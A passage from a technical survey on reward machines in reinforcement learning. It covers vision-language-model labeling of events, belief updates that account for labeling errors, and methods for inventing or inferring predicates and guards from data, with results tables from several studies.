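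The researchers then move each frame Gemma outputs to the nearest step at which the agent used its pickup action, up to four frames away. For example, if Gemma outputs frame 212 for the red box vanishing and the agent used the action at step 210, the event moves to step 210, where both *red* and *box* become true. Gemma's frame numbers can be approximate because the record of the agent's actions gives the exact timing.

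One drawback is that *red* and *box* now come from a single answer. If Gemma wrongly reports that the red box disappeared, the label is {red, box}, which looks like a real pickup. In GeoGrid, where there are separate questions for color and shape, a mistake about one often produces an impossible label that the system can discount.

### Accuracy for common and rare events

The table gives Gemma's results for all the propositions in GeoGrid and MiniWorld-Pickup together, for *circle* in GeoGrid, and for each proposition in OGBench-Scene. Precision is the share of Gemma's "true" labels that are correct. Recall is the share of true cases that Gemma labeled "true".

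| Proposition | Frames where it is true | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoGrid, all five | 6.3% | 99.6% | 94.5% | 98.9% |
| GeoGrid, *circle* | 4.3% | 99.4% | 88.5% | 98.7% |
| MiniWorld-Pickup, all five | 1.0% | 100.0% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Drawer unlocked | 51.8% | 98.3% | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| Window unlocked | 54.5% | 97.0% | 98.4% | 96.2% |
| Cube in drawer | 17.0% | 99.3% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
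| Drawer open | 31.9% | 74.6% | 56.3% | 90.1% |
| Window fully open | 36.1% | 59.0% | 42.8% | 40.3% |

Accuracy is misleading for rare events. A detector that always answered "no" would be 99% accurate in MiniWorld-Pickup, but the agent would never earn a reward. For *circle*, about one in nine reported circles is false, even though accuracy is 99.4%.

Gemma is right about "window fully open" 59.0% of the time, while always answering "no" would be right 63.9% of the time. Based on the table, Gemma reports a fully open window in 40% of the frames where it is fully open and in 30% of the frames where it isn't, so its answer carries very little information. Gemma recognizes most open drawers but also reports about a third of closed drawers as open.

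The three reliable propositions in this scene depend on the color of a handle or on whether the cube is visible, while the two unreliable ones depend on how far a panel has moved. Parac and Ardon therefore say the method works best when propositions correspond to visually unambiguous states.

Training the small network removed nearly all the errors in GeoGrid, where precision rose from 94.5% to 100.0%. Accuracy rose from 74.6% to 81.7% for the open drawer but stayed at about 58% for the window. This is probably because scattered mistakes cancel out over thousands of training frames, whereas the network learns any mistake that Gemma makes consistently.

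### A belief that uses error rates and physical limits

RM-VLM allows for wrong labels by keeping a machine-state belief. The independent update described earlier uses only the reported labels, but RM-VLM also takes into account which true labels are plausible. If L is the true label and M is the label that the detectors report, the new belief in machine state u′ is

b′(u′) ∝ Σ b(u) × P(L | u) × P(M | L), summed over every machine state u and label L for which δ(u, L) = u′.

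The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

P(M | L) describes the detectors' errors and is a product with one factor for each proposition. Each detector reports its proposition with a probability equal to its true positive rate (recall) when the proposition is true, and equal to its false positive rate when the proposition is false.

P(L | u) is the label prior, the probability of each true label while the machine is in state u. The language model writes it. It first sorts the propositions into lasting and momentary ones. For each machine state and lasting proposition, it then answers two questions: is the proposition true when the machine reaches this state, and can a single action change it? The answers translate into a probability:

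| | Can change at the next step | Cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| True on arrival | 1 − ε | 1 |
| False on arrival | ε | 0 |

The model also lists which momentary propositions can be true together. Its prior matched the expert's in 119 of 120 runs, but this required a suitable ε. The researchers picked ε to reproduce the expert's prior, using 0.005 for the robot arm and 0.116 for the other two environments.

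The machine has a separate state for a locked drawer, and the prior for "drawer open" is 0 in that state because a locked drawer can't open. If the detector wrongly reports that the locked drawer is open, the false label can't move the belief to the state for an open drawer.

Once the drawer is unlocked, the prior rises to 0.005. The small network reports about 97% of open drawers as open, and about 25% of closed ones, so a single "open" report raises the belief to only about 2%, and it takes four in a row to pass 50%. The delay does little harm because "drawer open" is a lasting proposition.

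### A red object without a shape

Parac and Ardon illustrate the update with a machine whose only task is to reach a red object in GeoGrid. Of the 64 cells, 58 are empty and each of the other six holds one object. The prior is therefore 58/64 for the empty label, 1/64 for each pairing of color and shape, and zero for *red* without a shape. In this example, each detector has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.05.

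The agent is on an empty cell, and the detectors report {red}. There are two main explanations:

- The cell is empty, *red* is a false report, and the other four detectors are right: 58/64 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.037.
- The agent is on a red object, and the detector for its shape missed it: 2/64 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.95³ ≈ 0.002.

A third explanation, that the agent is on a green or blue object, is too unlikely to matter. After scaling, the belief that the machine is still in its initial state is about 0.94. An agent that trusted the label would have counted the task as complete.

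If the detectors instead report {red, circle}, both reports would have to be false for the cell to be empty, which has a probability of about 0.002. The corresponding probability for a real red circle is about 0.011, so the belief that the task is complete rises to 0.84.

The belief in the initial state is 0.94 because red objects are rare and every object has a shape. With the same prior but only a *red* detector, it would be about 0.63, so the missing shape accounts for the rise from there to 0.94. With a flat prior, which treats every label as equally likely, the belief would be only about 0.05.

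The update still treats errors at different steps as independent, the same assumption that misled the robot in the gold mine. Suppose the detectors report {red} for the same empty cell every time. Each report multiplies the belief in the initial state by about 0.94, so the belief falls below one half after 11 steps.

The agent's reward at each step is the change in the total reward that it expects the machine to have paid so far. If reaching red is worth 1, the first false report earns about 0.06. If later labels lower the belief, the agent loses reward that it had gained. (Parac and colleagues instead average the rewards of the possible transitions at the current step.)

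### What the agents learned

Parac and Ardon trained agents on the recorded episodes using three ways of tracking the machine state, and compared them with agents that had the true labels. In GeoGrid and MiniWorld-Pickup, the tracking method made almost no difference because the labels were already good. The table gives average success rates over five runs for OGBench-Scene.

| Task | Trusting each label | Independent updates | RM-VLM's belief | True labels |
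|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and window | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close and lock both | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Put the cube in the drawer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Part of the improvement comes from the machines. The first two methods used machines without the extra states for unlocked drawers and windows, since those states exist only to support the prior. The table therefore doesn't separate the effect of the update formula from that of the extra states.

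The belief made up for the labeling errors in every task except closing and locking, where the success rate was 0.53 instead of 0.97. That task is the only one that requires detecting a closed drawer and a closed window.

However, the labels may not fully explain the low score. These agents used Implicit Q-Learning, which learns from recorded data. Flow Q-Learning, another algorithm of this kind, reached a success rate of 0.92 on the same task with the same reward. The reward therefore contained enough information to learn the task, and Implicit Q-Learning was more sensitive to errors in the reward. Flow Q-Learning isn't better in general, since it reached only 0.61 and 0.47 on the two cube tasks.

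The agents' success at opening the window is harder to explain, because the detector misses most fully open windows. One possible reason is that training pools the rewards from 1,000 recorded trajectories, so a slightly higher average reward for actually opening the window can favor the right behavior. The recordings also help, because an agent that only imitated them opened both the drawer and the window 60% of the time.

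In GeoGrid, agents also trained by interacting with the environment, using the small network as their labeling function. They performed as well as Ground-Compose-Reinforce agents whose detectors were trained on true labels.

### Flipped labels and the labels people still supply

Gemma's labels for GeoGrid are too accurate to test the belief there, so Parac and Ardon took the true labels and flipped each proposition with a fixed probability. They did this both in the training data and while testing the agents.

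| Task | Chance of a flip | Trusting each label | Independent updates | RM-VLM's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.5% | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Logic | 2% | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Logic | 5% | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| Safety | 0.5% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Safety | 2% | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Safety | 5% | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.79 |

At a 2% error rate, an agent that trusts each label has the wrong machine state at some point in 46% of Logic episodes. Independent updates fail completely on Logic at this rate because, without a prior, the small chances of error spread the belief over the machine's many states.

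These flips are independent, exactly as the formula assumes, so the test says little about errors that repeat.

The formula also needs each detector's true and false positive rates. Parac and Ardon estimated them by comparing the reported labels with true labels on a set of trajectories. A program can produce the true labels in a simulator, but a person would have to produce them for a real robot. Measuring a true positive rate near 90% to within about three percentage points takes roughly 100 frames in which the proposition is true. Getting that many for *circle* in GeoGrid means labeling about 2,300 frames, or 50 episodes of average length.

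The assumed error rates don't have to be exact. On Logic with 2% flips, assuming half the true error rate made no difference, and assuming twice the rate lowered success only from 0.79 to 0.77. But with 5% flips, assuming twice the rate reduced success to zero.

People or the simulator also supply other information, such as the two reference frames that each proposition needs. The researchers tested each agent repeatedly during training and kept the version that actually succeeded most often, which requires a reliable way to recognize success.

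### Asking about the whole task

A simpler approach is to skip the reward machine and have a vision-language model judge the whole task. Parac and Ardon tested two versions with Gemma. In one, Gemma receives the episode's frames in order and picks the first one in which it judges the task complete, and the agent gets its reward there. The other, Generative Value Learning, gives Gemma the frames in random order and has it estimate how complete the task is in each. Shuffling prevents Gemma from scoring frames higher just because they come later.

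| Task | Completion frame | Progress estimates | RM-VLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoGrid, Sequence | 0.14 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| GeoGrid, Logic | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Open the drawer and window | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| Close and lock both | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| Put the cube in the drawer | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| MiniWorld, ball, box, ball | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.93 |
| MiniWorld, Safety | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.56 |

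RM-VLM did better on all 12 tasks. On MiniWorld's Safety task, even true labels gave only 0.58, so most of the difficulty there is in learning the behavior.

The comparison favors RM-VLM somewhat. The simpler methods had only the scene description and the task in English, while RM-VLM had the expert's propositions, machines and priors as well as measured error rates. Part of its advantage therefore comes from that extra information.

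A smaller experiment suggests that memory is a large part of the benefit. For the task "reach a triangle, then a circle", the researchers measured how well Gemma's progress estimates followed the true order of the frames, where 1 is perfect. The score was 0.54 in the ordinary GeoGrid, whose images don't show which objects the agent has already visited. It rose to 0.88 when visited objects turned yellow, and to 0.99 when Gemma's own labels split the episode at the triangle. Splitting the question "a red object or a triangle" into two raised the score only from 0.93 to 0.94.

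Results for whole-task judging on real robots are mixed. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures. Chance is 0.5. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, and Gemma-4-31B scored 0.75. The models did well when the outcome depended on which object had moved, but none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on contact between parts.

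By the same measure, Gemma's labels in OGBench-Scene score about 0.98 for "drawer unlocked", 0.79 for "drawer open" and 0.55 for "window fully open". Dividing a task into propositions therefore helps when the resulting questions have clear visual answers, but it doesn't make every question easier.

Navasardyan and colleagues also found that Gemma tends to judge an attempt successful when the evidence is ambiguous, an error that an agent can learn to exploit. In one example from *RoboReward* (2026), Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that left a drawer closed and 2 out of 5 to one that pulled it open. *VLAW* (2026) reports fewer false successes when its system accepted a "yes" only if the model gave it a probability above 0.8.

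*TOPReward* (2026) judges whole tasks by combining the probabilities that a model gives to its answers under several prompts. In one test with Qwen3-VL-32B, it scored a successful attempt higher than a failed one about 96.5% of the time, over 279 attempts. But with the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, it picked the most complete attempt less often than chance on another benchmark, from *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

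Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators, including some based on recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The best were good at ranking finished attempts, but none reliably detected when a robot lost progress. Given two frames to compare, GPT-6.1 Sol detected 36% of the steps at which progress fell, and about a third of its detections were correct. A reward machine only needs the model to distinguish states, such as whether a drawer is open or closed, not to recognize that a change is a setback.

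### Single predicates in other benchmarks

Planning research has also tested how well these models answer questions about single propositions, called predicates in that field. *SYMBOLIZER* (2026) reports that models are much worse at deciding whether a predicate is true than at listing the objects in an image. *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of using a vision-language model. In one, the model answers yes-or-no questions such as "Is the agent holding a bowl?" and a conventional planner chooses the actions. In the other, the model chooses the actions itself.

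With colored blocks in full view, the yes-or-no method solved 46% of the tasks and direct planning solved 9%. In a simulated household, the yes-or-no method solved 5% and direct planning solved 34%. The household tasks require up to 120 answers, and one wrong answer can ruin the plan. If each answer were right 98% of the time and errors were independent, all 120 would be right in about 9% of attempts.

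GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken, was 86% to 98% accurate at judging whether the robot was holding an object, depending on the difficulty of the tasks, but only 53% to 59% accurate at judging whether something was open.

Keeping the model's uncertainty helps a planner, as it helps a reward machine. Azran, Navat and Keren (2026), in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, read the probabilities that GPT-4.1 gives to "true" and "false" and look for a plan that works in all likely situations. Their method solved 87%, 57% and 67% of simple, medium and hard household tasks, compared with 40%, 21% and 0% for a system that accepted each answer as certain. In one task, the model mistook a radio behind the gripper for a book in the robot's hand, but the planner found a plan that worked whether or not the robot was holding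 the book.

*Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026) describes a system that words each question in five ways and takes the majority answer. If each answer were right 80% of the time and the errors were independent, the majority would be right 94% of the time. But all five questions refer to the same image, so a misleading image can produce the same mistake in all five answers, making the majority less reliable than this calculation implies.

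The system therefore also has the model judge whether the view is good enough, and if not, the robot looks from somewhere else. None of the evaluators that Liang and colleagues tested could report that a view was insufficient, and RM-VLM's labeling prompt likewise accepts only 0 or 1. A robot can't look at a recorded episode again from somewhere else, but the prompt could allow a third answer. Azran and colleagues include "null" as a third answer, and when it is the most likely one, their system leaves its belief about that predicate unchanged.

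## Letting data choose the events

RM-VLM corrects for wrong labels, but it keeps the vocabulary that the expert or the language model first wrote. Researchers can also use data to choose the events. In robot planning, a model generates far more events than the robot needs, and recorded tasks determine which to keep. Other researchers start without any vocabulary and have a solver infer the events from rewards or an agent's behavior.

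### Many proposals, few survivors

*From Pixels to Predicates* (Athalye, Kumar et al., 2025) presents pix2pred, a method for learning to plan from a handful of demonstrations. The robot already has skills, such as grasping an object or wiping a table. It has to learn when each skill is possible and what the skill changes, and it describes both with predicates such as *cooked(?patty)*, where ?patty stands for any patty.

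People supply the demonstrations, a short description of each object and the predicates for stating goals. In the Cleanup task, for example, a Boston Dynamics Spot robot clears tables and wipes them. People recorded six demonstrations with their own hands and supplied four predicates, including one for whether a table has been wiped and one for whether an object is inside a container.

For each demonstration, pix2pred gives a vision-language model the skills' names and the images from before and after every skill. It then prompts the model for propositions that change, for others that matter, and finally for synonyms and antonyms of each. In a burger-making task, the model generated *cooked*, *grilled*, *prepared*, *raw* and *uncooked* for the same patty. A program then removes propositions about nonexistent objects, replaces the objects in the rest with blanks and deletes exact duplicates.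 GLM2FSA merged synonyms to keep its vocabulary small, but pix2pred collects them because the model may label one wording more accurately than another.

The pool usually contains more than 100 predicates. For the real robot, the model sometimes proposed over 1,000 propositions, so the researchers limited it to 25 per demonstration.

The same model then labels every proposition at every step as true, false or unknown, and unknown counts as false. After the first step, the prompt also includes the previous image, the previous labels and the name of the skill the demonstrator just used. The model has to describe the changes that skill should cause before it describes the current image. Athalye and colleagues found that comparing each scene with the previous one gave much better labels than judging a single scene.

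Using this method to assign rewards would be riskier. The demonstrations contain only successful skills, so assuming that a skill worked causes no errors in labeling them, but an agent in training often fails. If the model labels a cup as held because the robot has just tried to pick it up, the reward machine would reward the attempt. ARM-FM prohibits using raw actions as events to prevent this.

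### Planning time as a score

To choose among the proposals, pix2pred uses a score from *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning* (Silver, Chitnis and colleagues, 2022). For each candidate set of predicates, a program learns the preconditions and effects of every skill from the labeled demonstrations. It then uses these preconditions and effects to plan each demonstrated task, and estimates how long finding a working plan would take.

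Trying out every plan in full physical detail would be too slow. Silver and colleagues instead compare the plan's length with the demonstration's:

chance that the plan works = (1 − ε) × ε^|plan length − demonstration length|, with ε = 0.00001.

The demonstrations are nearly as short as possible, so a much shorter plan is suspicious. If it worked, the demonstrator would probably have used it.

In one of their examples, a robot must stack block 1 on block 2 and block 2 on block 3, but block 4 is on top of block 2. The table shows what happens as the program adds predicates, assuming a six-step demonstration.

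| Predicates besides the goal predicates | What the plan overlooks | Plan length | Estimated chance that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | the robot must pick up a block before stacking it | 2 | 10⁻²⁰ |
| *Holding* | block 4 is in the way | 4 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| *Holding*, *NothingAbove* | the hand can hold only one block | 5 | 10⁻⁵ |
| *Holding*, *NothingAbove*, *HandEmpty* | nothing | 6 | 0.99999 |

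A set that is too small therefore produces plans that are too short. Lower scores are better. A task adds about 100,000 to the score if none of its plans is likely to work. If one is likely to work, the task adds about 1,000 plus the number of steps the search considered.

A set of predicates that is too large does less direct harm. Silver and colleagues add a small penalty for each predicate's complexity, which keeps out predicates that make no difference. The search adds one predicate at a time, and in pix2pred it stops when the best addition improves the score by less than a fixed threshold. If the model mislabels a predicate in one image, the same skill seems to have a different effect in that demonstration, and the program learns an extra rule for a case that never happened. To limit this, pix2pred discards rules based on very few examples. In simulation, it also accepts a precondition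 that was true in only 80% of cases.

As a result, the search tends to keep the synonym that the vision-language model labels most consistently. From *clear*, *cooked*, *cool*, *grilling*, *raw* and *uncook*, it kept *cooked*.

Silver and colleagues also tested a score that measures only how well the predicates predict the effects of skills. With this score, the search chose good predicates but too few. In the blocks tasks, *Holding* and the goal predicates were enough to predict everything in the data, so the search left out *NothingAbove* and *HandEmpty*. The predicates learned with the planning score solved 98.4% of new block tasks, compared with 98.6% for hand-designed predicates and 3.2% for the goal predicates alone.

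The search is slow. Choosing three predicates from a pool of 100 takes 100 + 99 + 98 + 97 = 394 evaluations, including a last round in which no remaining predicate helps. Athalye and colleagues report that one evaluation can take many seconds. At ten seconds each, the search would take about an hour, or about 11 hours with a pool of 1,000.

### What the selection achieved

Athalye and colleagues tested the Spot robot on Cleanup and on Juice, in which it operates a juicer after ten demonstrations. They compared pix2pred with a vision-language model that saw the same demonstrations and wrote plans directly. Each entry is the number of starting situations, out of three, that led to a correct plan.

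| Test | Cleanup, pix2pred | Cleanup, direct | Juice, pix2pred | Juice, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New objects | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| New room | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| More objects | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| First new goal | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Second new goal | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total out of 15 | 15 | 11 | 10 | 5 |

Three attempts are too few to say much about any single test, but the totals favor pix2pred on both tasks.

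In simulated tasks, the selection step was essential. The method failed completely when the researchers kept every proposed predicate, and it did consistently worse when the vision-language model chose a small set itself than when the search chose it. In the burger tasks, the model chose the useful predicates *Cooked* and *Chopped*, but also *Raw*, *Whole* and *Available*, which were redundant or inconsistently labeled. The tests used GPT-4o in simulation and Gemini 2.0 Flash on the robot, and a current model might choose better.

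Selection methods can't help if the pool lacks a reliable detector for an event. In Juice, the model couldn't detect whether a cup was under the right valve, however the predicate was named, until the researchers marked the regions on the table. Spot's cameras can't capture its hand, so people had to supply *Holding* and *HandEmpty* directly. All the failures on the real robot came from predicates that the model evaluated incorrectly during the test.

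### Predicates as code, and learning from failure

In *VISUALPREDICATOR*, Liang, Kumar and colleagues (2024) have the model write each predicate as a Python function that can query a vision-language model. Their function for *Holding* first reads how far the gripper is open and returns false if it is open. Otherwise it crops the image to the robot and the block and queries the vision-language model on whether the robot is holding the block. This combines ARM-FM's kind of detector with RM-VLM's, and the gripper reading rules out some false positives. Other functions compute their result from existing predicates, for example to check whether a block is on a plate or on something that is on the plate.

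VisualPredicator has no demonstrations, so the robot learns from its own attempts. One prompt gives the model states in which a skill succeeded and states in which it failed, with instructions to write code that distinguishes them. A second has the model identify what changed during a successful use of a skill, and a third has it propose new predicates based on the existing ones.

Early in training, the robot may have no successful plans to use for the planning score. Until it has enough, the system scores a set of predicates by how accurately the learned skill descriptions classify the robot's attempts, with a preference for simple sets. The method solved nearly all test tasks in five simulated environments. A version that could read only object data, such as positions, couldn't reliably detect whether a jug was inside a coffee machine.

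*EXOPREDICATOR* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) adds changes that happen without further action by the robot, such as water heating up after the robot switches on a kettle. The system learns the predicates and the typical delays from one or two demonstrations and its own attempts. It favors sets of predicates that make the recorded episodes probable, with a prior toward smaller sets. It solved nearly all tasks in three environments and over 80% in the other two. A reward machine could use such predicates without the delays, because it only has to wait until a detector registers the event.

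*Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes UniPred, a system that trains the detectors instead of prompting or coding them. A language model first proposes how each skill affects a predicate. For example, picking up a toy would make "the toy is on the table" false. UniPred labels the demonstrations according to this pattern and trains a neural classifier on the labels. If the classifier can't fit them, the language model receives the training error and revises its proposal. Wang and colleagues report that UniPred succeeds two to four times as often as methods that rely on prompting and learns three to four times as fast as methods without a language model. A low training error means that something in the images follows the proposed pattern, but it may not be what the predicate's name suggests.

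### Useful for planning, or needed for the reward?

All four planning systems start with a given goal and score predicates higher if they help reach it. The high-scoring predicates may not include the ones that separate wanted from unwanted outcomes.

Suppose the cup robot plans with two skills, fetching a cup and bringing it to the desk, and a person states the goal as "a cup is at the desk". Every demonstration delivers the clean cup. A plan that delivers the dirty cup also takes two skills, so its planning score is also a 0.99999 chance of working. Adding *clean* can't raise that figure. It might narrow the planner's search slightly, but the improvement could easily fall below the threshold, in which case the vocabulary would again be too coarse. The person could fix this by putting *clean* into the goal, but then the person has chosen the event that matters most.

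The score can also keep predicates that don't belong in the reward. In one environment, Silver and colleagues' program invented a predicate for a block that is not on any target and made it a precondition for picking the block up. With this and another invented predicate, planning took 0.006 seconds, compared with 0.045 seconds for the hand-designed set. The precondition is sensible because there is usually no reason to move a block that is already on a target, but the robot can still move one. A reward machine with this precondition as a guard would not reward a robot for moving a placed block, even when it had a good reason to do so.

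ExoPredicator's Boil task shows how a learned model can miss an unwanted outcome. The robot must fill jugs with water and boil it without spilling any. The system learned that water spills if the faucet is on with no jug under it, but not that it also spills when the jug is full. A reward machine that detects spilled water directly wouldn't need either rule. One that penalizes "the faucet is on and no jug is under it" would miss the spill from a full jug.

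With a different score, the methods for proposing, labeling and searching could still work for reward machines. A person could mark recorded episodes as good or bad, and the score could be the number of good-bad pairs that have the same label trace. With 20 good and 20 bad episodes, there are 400 such pairs to compare. Adding *clean* would improve this score in the cup task. The score would also need a penalty for vocabulary size, because a vocabulary as fine as Vocabulary 3 separates almost every pair. None of the four systems uses such a score, and it could only catch faults that appear in the marked episodes.

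### Guards that read the observation

If the environment already gives the right rewards, they can replace those marks. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, use rewards to learn a machine that has no propositions. Each guard is instead a formula over the numbers in the agent's observation.

One task uses a 15 by 11 version of OfficeWorld. The agent must visit the left inner office, then the right one, and return to its starting position, earning rewards of 1, 2 and 10 respectively. An ordinary reward machine uses the guard *E* for the first office, while a symbolic reward machine can use "5 ≤ x < 6 and 5 ≤ y < 6" instead.

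This is closer to moving the labeling function into the guards than to removing it, although Krug and Neider describe it as removal. They also note that giving each formula a name and a detector that evaluates it produces an ordinary reward machine. With identical random seeds, both kinds of machine gave identical results. The practical advantage is that nobody has to choose the events in advance.

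Their learning algorithm, LSRM, works as follows:

1. Start with a machine that has a single state.
2. Train the agent with the current machine, and compare the machine's rewards with the environment's.
3. If they differ, save the episode.
4. Use a solver to find the machine with the fewest states that gives the right rewards in all saved episodes.
5. Restart training with the new machine.

In one version, a person supplies a list of possible guards. In the other, the solver gets only a template, a box with a lower and an upper limit for each number in the observation. The solver chooses the limits, four for a box over x and y, and can also use "outside the box" as a guard. A person still sets how many boxes each machine state may use.

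Krug and Neider prove that the learned machine eventually gives the same rewards as the true one in every episode that can occur. The proof assumes that the agent keeps encountering every possible sequence of states and that the template can express the true guards. The two machines can still differ in form. In one test, the learned machine had one state fewer because the episode ended with the last reward, so it didn't need a separate final state. The limits in the guards can also differ, since on a grid "4.3 ≤ x < 5.6" selects the same column as "5 ≤ x < 6".

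When positions are continuous, the limits become more precise with more data, but no finite number of episodes makes them exact. The learned box for the first office ran from about 4.99995 to 6.0005 in x and from about 5.002 to 6.0000005 in y. It differed from the true square over about 0.25% of the cell's area. Agents with learned machines reached the best possible reward on the grid and good but not optimal rewards in continuous environments. A standard deep learning agent that saw the last 100 observations did poorly.

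LSRM's biggest limitation is that someone must already have built the correct reward. It can reveal which events a reward depends on, but it can't choose events from an instruction in English. The events it finds also depend on the map. In the cup task, for example, a solver with access to both facts might return "the cup came from cell 5" instead of "the cup is clean".

Boxes also require observations made up of a few meaningful numbers. They work for a car that must return to a valley and almost stop, because the observation includes its position and speed. An 84 by 84 grayscale image has 7,056 numbers, so one box would need 14,112 limits. Limits on the brightness of individual pixels are also a poor way to describe an open drawer.

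The name "symbolic reward machine" also has an older meaning. In *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2022), Zhou and Li use it for a machine whose guards can depend on the agent's whole history. A person writes the machine's structure and leaves blanks for a program to fill in.

### Events inferred from behavior

The solver by Shehab and colleagues, described earlier, doesn't need rewards. It infers the labeling function and the automaton from pairs of histories after which an agent acts differently.

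If the environment has N states and the machine has at most m, histories longer than N × m² steps provably add no information. For a 4 by 4 grid and four machine states, that limit is 16 × 16 = 256 steps. The number of histories grows exponentially with their length, so nobody could check them all. In the experiments, however, nine steps were enough.

In one experiment, an agent patrolled four rooms in a fixed order. The solver found 36 solutions that differed only in the names of the machine states and propositions. The data therefore determine which cells belong together, but not which group is "room A". In a warehouse task, the solver separated the pickup location, the drop-off location, a danger zone of four cells and everything else.

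Collecting all the pairs takes a lot of effort, so the researchers also developed a method that selects them. It looks for pairs of histories that about half of the remaining candidates map to the same machine state and the other half map to different states. If the agent then acts differently after the two histories, the candidates that map them to the same state must be wrong. If it acts the same, no candidates are ruled out.

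In the patrol task, 1,152 candidates remained after six steps. If each appears under all 36 sets of names, only 32 differ in more than their names, and halving that number five times would leave one. With up to 250 pairs for each additional step, 96.6% of trials in the best setting reached the correct solution by step 13. The table compares the two methods.

| | All pairs, 9 steps | Selected pairs, 13 steps |
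|---|---|---|
| Pairs of histories | 414 million | 292,000 |
| Memory for the pairs | 24.76 GB | 0.147 GB |
| Average running time | 7,186 s | 3,545 s |

Both methods require a known model of the environment and the probability of each action after any history the method queries. In practice, researchers would have to estimate these probabilities from recordings, and Shehab and colleagues leave open how well the method would then work. The method also requires an agent that already does the task well. Its criterion suits reward machines better than planning time does, because it keeps the distinctions that change what the agent should do.

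### Can people still read the events?

Unlike language models, solvers and neural networks often don't give their events descriptive names. The planning method IVNTR, from *Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning* (2025), learns neural predicates with names such as P2_1. A person can infer what P2_1 means only from the skills that use it.

| Method | Example of an event | How a person can find out what it means |
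|---|---|---|
| pix2pred, from images | *cooked(?patty)* | read the name |
| pix2pred, from object data | a surface's z value is above 1.59 | see which skill makes it true |
| VisualPredicator | a Python function for *Holding* | read the code and the question in it |
| IVNTR | P2_1 | see which skills need it or make it true |
| LSRM | 5 ≤ x < 6 and 5 ≤ y < 6 | find the square on a map |
| Shehab and colleagues' solver | a numbered group of cells | find the cells on a map |

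In the second example, a kitchen task, turning a knob makes the predicate true. The predicate must be true before the robot can boil a kettle by pushing it onto the burner, so it seems to mean that the burner is on, although the formula has no term for heat.

A readable name can also mislead. *Cooked* describes the intended event, but the labels may follow something else, such as whether the patty has been on the grill. A box specifies exactly when the machine changes state, but not why. If someone moves the office, the box still refers to the old square. A language model could suggest the name "left inner office" from the map, but the reward would still depend on the coordinates.
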